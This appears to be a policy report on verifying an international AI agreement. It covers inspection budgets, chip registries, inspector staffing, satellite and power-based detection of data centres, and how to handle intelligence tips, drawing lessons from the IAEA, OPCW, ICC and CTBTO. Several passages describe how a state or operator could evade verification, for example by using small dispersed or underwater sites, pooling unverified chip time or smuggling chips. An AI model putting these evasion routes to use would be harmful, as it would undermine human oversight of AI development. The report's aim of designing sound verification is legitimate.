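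The members that temporarily hold the absent state's votes will lose power when it joins, however they divide those votes. After a proportional division, B's share would fall from 70% to 25% if A joined. After an equal division, B's share would fall only from 33% to 25%, but C's would fall from 33% to 17%. The member that gains most from A's absence may therefore try to prolong it, which would be easier if admission needed the council's approval.

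The IAEA's history suggests that founders should not leave a late joiner's council seat to be settled by amendment. After China joined in 1984, the members agreed to change the rule on designated seats to make room for it, but the amendment did not enter into force until 1990. In 1999 they approved a wider enlargement of the Board, which as of September 2026 still lacked the ratifications it needed to take effect.

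A founding treaty can avoid that delay by stating which seat the absent power will get, how many votes the seat will carry and how the other members' votes will shrink. The power should be able to claim the seat by notification, as eligible states can in the Ukraine tribunal's Management Committee. Until then the seat should carry no votes, and the council should calculate its majorities from its existing members.

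Waiting may be justified if the body could do nothing useful without the absent power. For example, the two-member council in the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety group, could not work with only one member. In other cases, an offer of membership without a deadline gives the power little reason to hurry. Intelsat's interim agreement let a signatory that had not yet ratified send an observer, who could speak but not vote, for nine months. After that, the other members took over the missing state's quota.

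## Planning and running the work in member states

Inspectorates usually work in a yearly cycle. The members approve a programme and budget, and the secretariat decides how many inspectors it can afford and which sites they will visit. After the visits, analysts compare the results with what the state has declared and draft a finding. The state can reply before the council decides what to do, and the body then publishes at least a summary.

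A major power's absence disrupts this routine less than it disrupts the body's founding, because inspectors in member states seldom need anything from a non-member. Late payments, uncooperative members and a shortage of trained staff delay inspectors more often.

### Who pays, and for how many inspections

Members of the IAEA and the OPCW approved two-year programmes in 2025, while the ICC's members vote on a budget every year.

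| | IAEA | OPCW | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | €442.1 million (2026) | €82.9 million (2026) | About €195 million (2025) |
| Part for inspection or prosecution | €171.4 million | €33.2 million | Roughly a third |
| Staff | About 350 inspectors | About 500 in all | More than 900 in all |
| Caseload | Over 3,000 field checks in 190 states (2024) | 210 industry inspections planned for 2026 | About a dozen active investigations |

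The number of IAEA inspectors comes from heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*, and the number of field checks comes from the IAEA.

The IAEA's secretariat proposed a budget that would keep up with inflation, but members agreed only to the same sum as in 2025, which cut the proposal by 3.8% a year. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) also lists €159.4 million of work for 2026 that has no regular funding. Donors can choose which of these projects to support, so a rich member has more influence over the programme than its vote alone gives it.

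Members may also fail to pay their share of an approved budget. According to the EU, IAEA members still owed €124.2 million of their 2025 contributions, nearly a third of the total.

At the OPCW, the budget fixes the number of inspections. Before the pandemic, its inspectors visited 241 industrial sites a year. The OPCW (2025) adopted a budget that pays for only 210 in 2026, a cut of 13%, and for 241 again in 2027. India welcomed the flat budget in its *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) but pressed the secretariat to make sure that inspections returned to 241. The members also called on 32 states to pay their arrears.

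A government that wants fewer inspections can insist on a flat budget or pay its contributions late, without opposing any inspection. The founders of an AI body could make this harder by writing a minimum number of inspections into the charter and funding them from compulsory contributions.

### How the IAEA reaches a conclusion about a state

A non-nuclear-weapon state in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA. Most have also accepted an additional protocol, which requires them to supply more information and open more places to inspectors. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had such a protocol in force. Many submit their declarations through a secure website.

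The secretariat has an evaluation group for each state, made up of staff with different specialities. The group first works out how the state could obtain material for a bomb. The state might divert fuel from a declared store, misuse a declared enrichment plant or build a secret one. The group then estimates how long each route would take. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) sorts these routes by whether they would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. Short routes that involve plutonium or highly enriched uranium get the most checks.

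The estimates could easily vary with the group's opinion of the government. To limit this, experts from several members, including the United States and Russia, helped the secretariat define a model secret plant with standard processing times. By mid-2025 the secretariat had used the revised method for 45 states. It found that most needed no more visits than before, and some needed fewer.

The group uses its analysis to plan the year's work. Inspectors count fuel, weigh containers, check seals and take samples. Cameras and sensors record between visits, and many send their data directly to the IAEA's offices. Most of this work checks what states have declared. In 2018 only 183 of 3,011 field checks were "complementary accesses", visits under an additional protocol in which inspectors can look for undeclared activity, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities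 in 2018*.

Analysts then draw up a balance for each plant that handles loose material. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left, but inspectors measure 518 kg. If the combined measurement error is typically about 1.5 kg, this 2 kg gap is unremarkable, but a 10 kg gap would need an explanation. Analysts also use satellite images, trade data and samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. The IAEA has its own laboratory near Vienna and a network of 26 others, some in China, Russia and the United States.

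If the secretariat finds an inconsistency, it usually asks the state to explain it before raising it with the Board. The evaluation group writes its conclusions in a report that internal committees review. Each year, separate teams re-examine the reports on a few states. The Director General presents the results to the Board in June, and the IAEA publishes a shorter statement.

The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states remained in peaceful use in 2025, according to the EU's statement to the Board (EU, 2026). This "broader conclusion" means that inspectors also found no sign of undeclared material. They were still working towards the same conclusion for another 63 states with the necessary agreements.

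Under the usual agreement, the Board can act without proof of diversion if the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". A state therefore cannot protect itself by hiding the evidence.

Iran shows how a member state can, in practice, stop an international body's work. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended co-operation and the inspectors had to leave. The IAEA's Director General asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and new design information for the damaged plants (IAEA, 2025). Iran replied on 2 February 2026 that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). The safeguards agreement gave Iran no right to suspend inspections, but Iran still did not let the inspectors back in.

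The IAEA could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) introduces another resolution, which France, Germany, Britain and the United States put to the Board in June 2026.

Inspectors also lost access to some nuclear material in Ukraine, but the EU attributed the loss to conditions outside Ukraine's control. The IAEA withheld the broader conclusion there too, but reported no sign of a proliferation problem. An AI body would likewise need to distinguish between a member that refuses access and one that cannot provide it.

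### A routine chemical inspection

OPCW inspectors once spent much of their time watching states destroy chemical weapons. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, and most routine inspections now take place at ordinary chemical plants.

States declare each year which plants make or use the chemicals the treaty covers. For the less sensitive plants, the secretariat chooses sites partly at random, giving more weight to those that could more easily switch to making weapons and spreading the visits among countries. No state has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. The state gets at least five days' notice, and the team normally has 24 hours at the plant. The inspectors compare records and equipment with the declaration and look for signs that the plant has made a chemical weapon.

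Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors discuss their preliminary findings with the inspected state within 24 hours of finishing and complete a factual report within ten days. The state can add written comments, and the report and comments go to the Director-General within 30 days. The inspectors record what they saw and how far the state co-operated, and leave the member states to decide whether it broke the treaty.

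The Executive Council does not vote on routine inspections, so it cannot stop them. A state can reject particular inspectors when the secretariat circulates their names, but not once a visit is under way.

Investigations of suspected weapons programmes do not fit this timetable. Since the fall of the Assad government in December 2024, the OPCW has been trying to establish what remains of Syria's programme. The OPCW (2026) reports that more than 100 locations may have been involved, and that its secretariat visited only 20 of them between March 2025 and the report's release in April 2026. At that rate, the rest would take about four more years. In January 2026, Syrian officials also handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents.

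OPCW investigators trying to identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria asked whether there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that a particular force was responsible. This standard is lower than the one a criminal court needs to convict, but it is defensible because the investigators could not imprison anyone.

### From a preliminary examination to charges at the ICC

The ICC Prosecutor works case by case rather than from a yearly list of sites. A case can begin with a request from a member state, a referral by the UN Security Council, or information from victims and other sources. The standard of evidence it must meet then rises at almost every stage.

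| Stage | Who decides | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary examination | Prosecutor | A reasonable basis to investigate |
| Investigation on the Prosecutor's own initiative | Pre-trial judges | The same |
| Arrest warrant | Pre-trial judges | Reasonable grounds to believe the person committed the crime |
| Confirmation of charges | Pre-trial judges | Substantial grounds to believe it |
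| Conviction | Trial judges | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt |

During the preliminary examination, the Prosecutor's staff ask whether the court has jurisdiction, whether the crimes are serious enough and whether national courts are already dealing with them. They have no deadline, and the examination of Colombia lasted from 2004 to 2021. If the Prosecutor opens an investigation, staff interview witnesses, collect documents and apply for warrants against individuals. The judges confirm the charges only after a hearing where the defence can challenge the evidence. The War Crimes Commission of the 1940s, by contrast, listed people as accused without hearing from them.

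The case against Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, shows how long this can take. The Prosecutor began examining killings in his "war on drugs" in February 2018, and judges authorised an investigation in September 2021. The Philippine government then asked the court to leave the matter to national investigators, and the Prosecutor paused the work until judges allowed it to resume in January 2023. Judges issued a warrant in March 2025, and Philippine authorities arrested Duterte within days. By then, though not because of the court, the alliance between Duterte's family and his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., had broken down.

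Several authorities can stop or delay a case at the International Criminal Court. Pre-trial judges can refuse to authorise an investigation, as they did over Afghanistan in 2019, though appeal judges later overruled them. A state can ask the Prosecutor to defer to its own genuine investigation. The Security Council can suspend a case for 12 months at a time, but that takes nine votes and no veto, so the United States, China or Russia cannot obtain a suspension alone. Governments can also decline to arrest a suspect, and American sanctions on court staff have made the court's work harder.

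An AI body could likewise require stronger evidence as the consequences grow. A discrepancy in a company's chip records might be enough for a visit, for instance, while a finding that a government had broken the agreement would need much stronger evidence. The IAEA's rule could apply when a government refuses access, so that the government doesn't benefit from refusing.

### What AI inspectors could check

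AI inspectors would first need to know where the advanced chips are. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes giving each chip a unique identity, recording its owners in a registry and auditing a random sample. Few companies make these chips, so a registry could start from their sales records.

On a visit, inspectors would compare chips' serial numbers with the registry. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If a data centre had declared 10,000 chips and secretly removed 1% of them, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Inspectors could then install cameras and seals to detect later removals. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that all of this could begin immediately if governments granted access.

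Establishing what the chips are doing is harder, because a data centre that trains a dangerous model may look much like one that answers customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart describe an accounting method in which the operator records its jobs, inspectors verify as many as they can, and both sides calculate whether the unverified time would be enough for a violation.

Suppose an agreement requires advance notice of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that Belfield discusses. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could complete such a run in about a month. If inspectors can account for 95% of its chip time, the remaining 5% would take around 19 months to do the same work. But 20 such data centres could pool their unverified time and finish in a month. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites,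 so Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres as well.

Interviews can reveal what the records leave out. An engineer may know that a project changed its name or that managers moved a job to another site. Inspectors would need to speak to staff without their employer in the room, and members would have to protect those who talked. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for many kinds of claim, but both methods are weaker in countries where employees fear the government more than they trust the inspectors.

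| Task | Methods available now | Methods still in development |
|---|---|---|
| Locate chips | Registry, serial-number checks, cameras and seals | Location reports from chips that resist tampering |
| Check their use | Job records, interviews, supervised access to code | Repeating sampled jobs in a data centre that both sides trust; secure processors attached to chips |
| Prevent a large training run | Removing or disconnecting chips | Limits on data links that an operator cannot bypass |
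| Test a model | Tests on the company's premises | Proof, secure against a government, that the tested model is the one in use |

Work on locating chips has advanced since 2024. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software that could estimate which country a chip was in, partly from how long the chip took to exchange signals with a server. The software could help an honest owner find stolen chips, but inspectors could not rely on it, because owners can decline to install it.

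Progress on secure processing has been less encouraging. One way to test a model without exposing its code is to run it in a protected part of a chip that the operator cannot read or alter. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced government. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company supported that doubt by extracting secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which a government hiding something in its own data centre would have.

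Data-link limits might be ready sooner. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The group could still send text to customers, but it could not easily train a model jointly with other groups, which requires sharing much more data. Scher and Thiergart think these limits need only minor changes to existing equipment. The limits also protect trade secrets, because inspectors would check the cables and switches without seeing any code.

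Where inspectors need to see code or model files, they could read them on the company's premises, on machines that prevent copying. A company representative could be present, and the published report could leave out the technical details. Belfield also describes a proposal to send coded challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared job, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work.

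Foreign ownership of data centres creates a problem that nuclear and chemical inspectorates rarely face on this scale. American companies own many of the large data centres in Europe. If the United States stayed out of an AI body, members could still admit inspectors to the data centres on their territory. But the code and the records of computing jobs might be in the United States, and the US government could forbid the companies to hand them over. Members could require companies to keep the necessary records locally as a condition of operating there.

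### How many inspectors it would take

Suppose members have 200 data centres to inspect. A team of three visits each centre four times a year, and each inspector spends ten working days on a visit, including analysis. The work takes 200 × 4 × 3 × 10 = 24,000 inspector-days a year. If an inspector has 180 usable days after leave, training and other duties, the body needs 134 inspectors.

| Visits to each data centre per year | Inspector-days | Inspectors needed |
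|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 67 |
| 4 | 24,000 | 134 |
| 6 | 36,000 | 200 |
| 12 | 72,000 | 400 |

The IAEA's experience suggests that 134 inspectors may be too few. Its inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or about 40 days each if there were 350 of them. If three of the ten days in the example were on site, each AI inspector would spend about 54 days a year in the field.

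The IAEA spends roughly €490,000 on verification per inspector, which also covers analysts, laboratories and equipment. At the same rate, 134 AI inspectors would cost about €66 million a year, or four-fifths of the OPCW's budget. An AI body would not need radiation laboratories, but it would probably have to pay higher salaries.

Inspecting every site equally often would be wasteful. If the 50 largest data centres had four visits a year and the other 150 had one, 59 inspectors would be enough. Operators could respond by moving restricted work to the smaller sites, so the secretariat should add some visits at random.

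More frequent visits are an inefficient way to catch a short violation. The training run in the earlier example takes a month and could fit between two quarterly visits. Monthly visits would require 400 inspectors, more than the IAEA has for the whole world, and could still miss a violation. Inspectors would do better to collect continuous records from cameras, seals and network equipment, and use their visits to check that nobody has tampered with them. The IAEA increasingly works this way, and at seven Canadian facilities it now uses image-recognition software to reduce the time inspectors spend reviewing camera footage.

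### Recruitment and divided loyalties

A new body could not hire 134 experienced AI inspectors, because the profession hardly exists. The IAEA gives new inspectors a six-month introductory course, and 11 people completed it in the year to June 2025. If an AI body ran two courses of that size a year, it would need about six years to train 134 inspectors. It could train larger classes only if members let trainees practise in working data centres, as IAEA members let trainees practise in nuclear plants.

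The body would also compete for staff with AI companies, which pay far more than international organisations. It could offer shorter contracts to people who want to return to industry. Staff hired from an AI company should not inspect that company or its direct competitors for some years. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, which brings in people with recent experience but means the organisation regularly loses those who know it best.

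Governments can fill staffing gaps quickly by seconding, or lending, their own experts, but a seconded expert may keep working for the government that pays the salary. The UN Special Commission, which searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, depended heavily on seconded experts. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made its accusation much easier to believe. When the Security Council created a successor that December, it required the staff to be UN employees.

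An AI body will probably need some experts seconded from governments at first. It should pay them itself, publish which government sent them and keep them off inspections in which that government has a strong interest. These precautions should cover experts from friendly members too, because a government that depends on the absent power for chips or intelligence may pass on what its expert learns. The absent power would then learn members' secrets without admitting inspectors to its own sites.

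Access rules can limit the damage from a single disloyal employee. The IAEA sends samples to outside laboratories under code numbers, so the analysts do not know which country they came from. An AI body could likewise separate the people who check chip counts from those who see model code. These rules would not stop a determined intelligence service. According to heise online, the Bush administration wiretapped Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, because it considered him too lenient towards Iran, even though the United States was an IAEA member.

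### Decisions that cannot wait for a full report

The IAEA aims to detect within a month if a state diverts enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. A year after the attacks on Iran, it still could not verify the country's uranium stock. Its yearly evaluations suit a government that co-operates, but an emergency can begin and end before the next report is due.

An AI body could face even shorter deadlines. Inspectors who suspect an undeclared training run may have only weeks before the model is finished, and the operator can delete the records in minutes. Waiting 30 days for the state's comments would be fair to the state but might leave little to inspect.

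The charter can separate emergency measures from findings that a state has broken the agreement. The director-general could order an operator to preserve its records immediately, which would cost little if the suspicion proved wrong. But shutting down 100,000 chips for three days would cost about $14 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The director-general might therefore need the council's approval to extend a shutdown beyond the first day, and the body could compensate the operator for a false alarm. The state would keep its right to reply before the council made a finding.

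## Finding out what the non-member is doing

A body whose inspectors cannot enter a state can learn about it only from what it can measure from outside and from what companies, informants and other governments choose to share.

The network that detects nuclear explosions is the best-tested example of monitoring a non-member. North Korea has never signed the test-ban treaty and hosts none of the network's stations, yet the network detected all six of the country's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. It could locate each explosion within hours, but proving that an explosion was nuclear was much harder.

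### From a ground tremor to a bulletin

The network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when it is complete. The test-ban organisation, CTBTO, had certified 307 of these 337 facilities by February 2026.

| Type of station | Number planned | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Shock waves in the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the ocean |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-frequency sound in the air |
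| Radionuclide | 80, half of them also equipped for noble gases | Radioactive particles and gases |

The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Pearce describes how the centre processes the data in *North Korea*, using the test of 9 October 2006 as an example. Computers look for signals that at least two primary seismic stations received from the same event, and issue a preliminary list within two hours. The list usually has well over 100 events a day. Most are earthquakes or mine blasts, and some are not real events.

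Analysts then check each event, add data from the auxiliary stations and publish the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Under the treaty, they would have 48 hours after the end of the day in question to do this. Finally, a program screens out events that look natural or clearly non-nuclear. Ten events from 9 October 2006 remained after this screening, including the North Korean one.

Every member receives the data and the bulletins, so a small state without sensors of its own can check what a larger one claims.

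### North Korea's six tests

CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013) attributes the rising station counts across the first three tests to the network's growth and the size of the 2013 explosion. The 2006 magnitude comes from *The Capability for Seismic Monitoring of the North Korean Test Site* (2007).

| Test | Stations in the later analysis | Magnitude | Area within which it took place | Radioactivity linked to the test |
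|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 22 | 4.1 | 880 km² | Xenon, after two weeks |
| 25 May 2009 | 61 | 4.5 | 265 km² | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 96 | 4.9 | 181 km² | Xenon, after 55 days |
| 6 January 2016 | 77 | 4.85 | 214 km² | Inconclusive |
| 9 September 2016 | More than 100 | 5.1 | – | None reported |
| 3 September 2017 | 134 | 6.1 | 109 km² | None |

Members had the first results about 90 minutes after North Korea's 2009 nuclear test. In 2013 they had them in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. First estimates can be rough. In 2006 the computers placed the explosion within an area of almost 2,500 km², and analysts narrowed this to less than 1,000 km², the largest area the treaty would let inspectors search. In 2017 the first magnitude estimate, based on 36 stations, was 5.8. Analysts later raised it to 6.1, which means about twice as much ground motion.

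Seismologists can usually distinguish an explosion from an earthquake because an explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. But seismic waves do not show what kind of explosive was used. According to CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017), an explosion can "only be classified as nuclear" once stations detect the corresponding radioactivity in the air.

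The most useful evidence is radioactive xenon, a gas that fission produces and that can seep through rock without reacting with it. In 2006 a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 km from North Korea's test site, measured raised levels of xenon-133. Weather models showed that the gas could have come from North Korea.

A station at Takasaki in Japan did not detect radioactive xenon until 55 days after North Korea's 2013 nuclear test. Xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity about every five days, so less than a thousandth of what the test produced would have remained. The station also found xenon-131m, which decays more slowly, and analysts calculated from the ratio of the two that the fission had taken place more than 50 days earlier. A reactor could have produced the same gases, and CTBTO (2013) was still ruling out other sources when it announced the detection. Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues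 (2014), in *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System*, judged that the test was the likely source but could not tell which fissile material North Korea had used.

The network found no radioactivity from North Korea's largest nuclear test, in 2017. Few people doubted that the explosion was nuclear, because North Korea had announced a nuclear test and a chemical explosion of that size would have needed something like 100,000 tonnes of explosives. If the network found no radioactivity from a small, unannounced explosion, there would be doubt about whether it was nuclear, and CTBTO cannot yet inspect the site to find out.

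### The disputed signals of June 2020

In February 2026 the US government accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. An American official put the event's magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, first replied that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later, CTBTO (2026) said in a second statement that the network had recorded "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". The network can identify tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Both events were far below that level, and Floyd said the data could not show what had caused them.

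The seismologist Ben Dando reached the same conclusion in an NPR report that Connecticut Public (2026) carried. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing that supported or disproved the American claim. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing.

Floyd's two statements are compatible, but nobody could have learned of the signal from the first. He would have done better to publish the signal and the network's detection limit together. Still, the signal came from one of the network's own stations, in Kazakhstan, so experts outside the US government could examine it. An accusation based only on American intelligence would have been much harder to test.

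### Satellites, heat and electricity

Even a power as large as China could not hide the construction of 320 missile silos, which outside researchers discovered in 2021 (Korda 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*). Large AI data centres are also hard to hide, because they need a lot of electricity and must get rid of heat.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, searches satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. In its *Methodology*, analysts estimate a site's capacity from the number and size of its cooling units. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model estimated about 30 megawatts (MW) of cooling per tower, or 210.5 MW in total, and a permit document gave almost exactly the same figure.

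Epoch's estimates of the power a site's computers use are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. An estimate of 100 MW therefore means the true figure is probably between 71 and 140 MW. Bigger mistakes happen when analysts misidentify equipment. They once calculated an unrealistic 1,500 MW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

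Completeness is a bigger problem than accuracy. Epoch estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, where companies publish plans and local governments put permits online. Analysts would probably find a smaller share of the capacity in a country that kept such documents secret.

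An operator can evade satellites by keeping each site small. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect at about 10 MW, enough to power some 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the chip speed assumed earlier for inspections, 10,000 chips would take nine and a half months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Ten such sites could finish in a month if they could work together efficiently.

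A government could also build a data center underground or under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s is feasible but would be extremely hard to maintain. It would be easiest to detect during construction, because few factories make the pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables can be tracked. A data center in a disused mine would be easier to maintain and easier to disguise during construction.

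Heat images can show whether a finished building is in use. SatVu, a company that sells them, says it can detect when a data centre starts operating, but a buyer should want independent tests of that claim. The images do not show what the computers are doing. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* includes a SatVu image of a 700 MW site that mines cryptocurrency rather than training AI. An operator could also hide some of the heat by releasing it into a river.

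Electricity statistics are useful mainly for checking a suspected site. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* equates 30 gigawatts with about 2.5% of China's generation, so a hidden 100 MW data centre would add less than 0.01%, too little to detect in national figures. Local meter readings would reveal more, but the non-member's utilities hold them, and they would not cover an operator that uses private generators.

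### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart expect keeping track of chips to be more reliable than searching for secret buildings, partly because there are so few companies in the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. A body with these companies' production and sales records could estimate how many chips a non-member had bought.

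The value of foreign sales and customs records depends on which power is absent. Russia imports nearly all its advanced chips, so the records would cover most of its supply, apart from smuggled chips. China also makes its own chips, and for those the records would show only the machines and parts it bought abroad to make them. If the United States stayed out, Taiwanese and South Korean companies would still know what American firms had ordered, but Washington could press them to keep it secret.

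Public information already reveals who owns most frontier AI chips, but much less about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. In the same count, Epoch had identified the locations of only 15% of the chips.

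Smuggling makes sales records less reliable. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, enough for about fourteen sites of the smallest size that satellites can detect. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Workers had relabelled some of them with the name of an invented company. Such investigations can reveal routes and buyers, but they begin with smugglers somebody noticed, so they are a poor basis for estimating the total.

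### Published models and people who talk

A non-member's developers often publish their models, and a body can test those without anyone's permission. It can also check what the developers report about training. A common rule estimates the number of arithmetic operations used in training as six times the number of parameters the model uses at each step times the number of word fragments in its training data.

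For its V3 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion word fragments, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. It also reported 2.8 million chip-hours, so each chip would have performed about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is a plausible speed for the chips it said it used, so the figures are consistent, but DeepSeek stated that they left out earlier research and experiments. A developer can also publish a weak model and keep a stronger one for itself.

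Whistleblowers can describe work that can't be detected from outside. In 1986 the technician Mordechai Vanunu gave a British newspaper photographs and a description of Israel's secret nuclear weapons program. The newspaper had a nuclear physicist question him before it published. Israeli agents kidnapped him, and he spent 18 years in prison. An AI engineer in a non-member state could face similar treatment, and the body could offer little protection unless a member granted asylum. Small projects also employ fewer people who might talk.

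A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that nothing is there. Suppose the body thinks there is a 20% chance that a non-member has a secret training site, and its satellite search would find half of such sites. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 11%. If two more methods that would each find half of such sites also found nothing, the chance would fall to about 3%, but only if the methods failed independently, and a government that hides a building from satellites will probably also falsify the purchase records and watch the staff.

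### Software progress and rented computers

Better software lets a developer reach the same result with fewer chips, and new training methods don't show up in satellite images or customs data. Researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in a little over two years. The site it requires, easy to see today, would then be at the limit of detection. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of chip-based enforcement to fail as models need less computing.

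Published papers and job advertisements offer some clues about software progress. The body could also regularly test released models to see how much performance their developers get from each unit of computing. None of this would reveal a method that a company used only internally.

Rented computing is also hard to detect, because satellite images of a data centre don't show who is using it. A Chinese developer could train a model in someone else's data centre in Malaysia, or a Russian developer could do so in the Gulf. Epoch's analysts often cannot tell who uses a site even when they know its size and owner.

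If the host state is a member, it can require cloud companies to identify their customers and report large computing jobs. A customer might hide behind a shell company or divide the job among several providers, so the host should ask who ultimately pays. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two included identity checks by computing providers and only one restricted non-members' use of cloud services. If the host is also outside the body, chip sales records may be the best remaining evidence.

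### Tips from members' intelligence services

Members' intelligence services can fill some of these gaps, but they will choose what to pass on, and some of it will be wrong.

In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA letters that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. IAEA staff compared their form, dates and signatures with genuine documents, and noticed that one letter bore the name of a minister who had left office years earlier. On 7 March the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the letters were not authentic. This did not change the US decision to invade Iraq, and the invasion began less than two weeks later.

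An AI body should first ask what the source saw directly, and whether two governments' reports come from the same informant. It can then look for evidence of its own. If a source reports 20,000 chips in a warehouse, for instance, the building should need about 20 MW of power. The staff could order satellite images to look for cooling equipment and ask members for shipping records.

Intelligence agencies often share information on condition that nobody publishes it. The body can accept that condition for a lead, but it should base a public finding on evidence it can show, or at least describe in enough detail for others to check. It should also disclose in its report that a government supplied the lead. Otherwise readers may think the lead and the resulting evidence are independent discoveries.

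The UN Special Commission's experience in Iraq shows the danger of information flowing the other way. The Commission had good reason to eavesdrop, because Iraq was hiding weapons documents and moving them ahead of inspections. From 1996 its inspectors recorded the radio traffic of the Iraqi security services. They needed foreign agencies to decode the recordings, and by 1998 the United States had taken control of much of the operation. The Washington Post reported in March 1999 that, without the Commission's knowledge, American agents had also hidden equipment in its monitoring system to spy on Iraq's military.

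The inspectors had already left Iraq when these reports appeared, having withdrawn in December 1998 just before American and British forces bombed the country. But the reports made it harder for them to return, and Russia was already demanding that the Commission's chairman, Richard Butler, be dismissed. UN weapons inspectors did not resume work in Iraq until November 2002, under the Commission's successor. For almost four years, governments had to guess at Iraq's weapons from older findings and defectors' stories.

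Hans Blix, who led the new inspectorate, wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to inspectors. An AI body should adopt the same rule. It could tell a government whether its tip was useful, but should not pass on raw data that other members could not see.

### How to report a finding about a non-member

The body should grade the evidence for each claim separately, because strong evidence for one claim can make a weaker one look better supported than it is. For example, satellite images may prove that a data centre exists without showing what it is used for.

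| Grade | Evidence needed | Nuclear example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | Two independent kinds of evidence, one of which the body can publish, and no plausible alternative | An explosion took place at North Korea's test site in September 2017 | A large data centre is operating at a given site |
| Probable | Good evidence, with an unlikely alternative still open | The xenon at Takasaki in 2013 came from North Korea's test | The site has between 70,000 and 140,000 advanced chips |
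| Unresolved | The evidence fits several explanations | The cause of the two signals of June 2020 | The site is training a model above the agreed limit |
| Uncorroborated | One government's or informant's word | A secret test that one agency reports | A hidden site that one engineer describes |

The secretariat should publish observations quickly and conclusions later. A first notice could give the time, the place and the smallest activity the method would have detected. The secretariat should not publish uncorroborated claims, but it may share them with the council in confidence.

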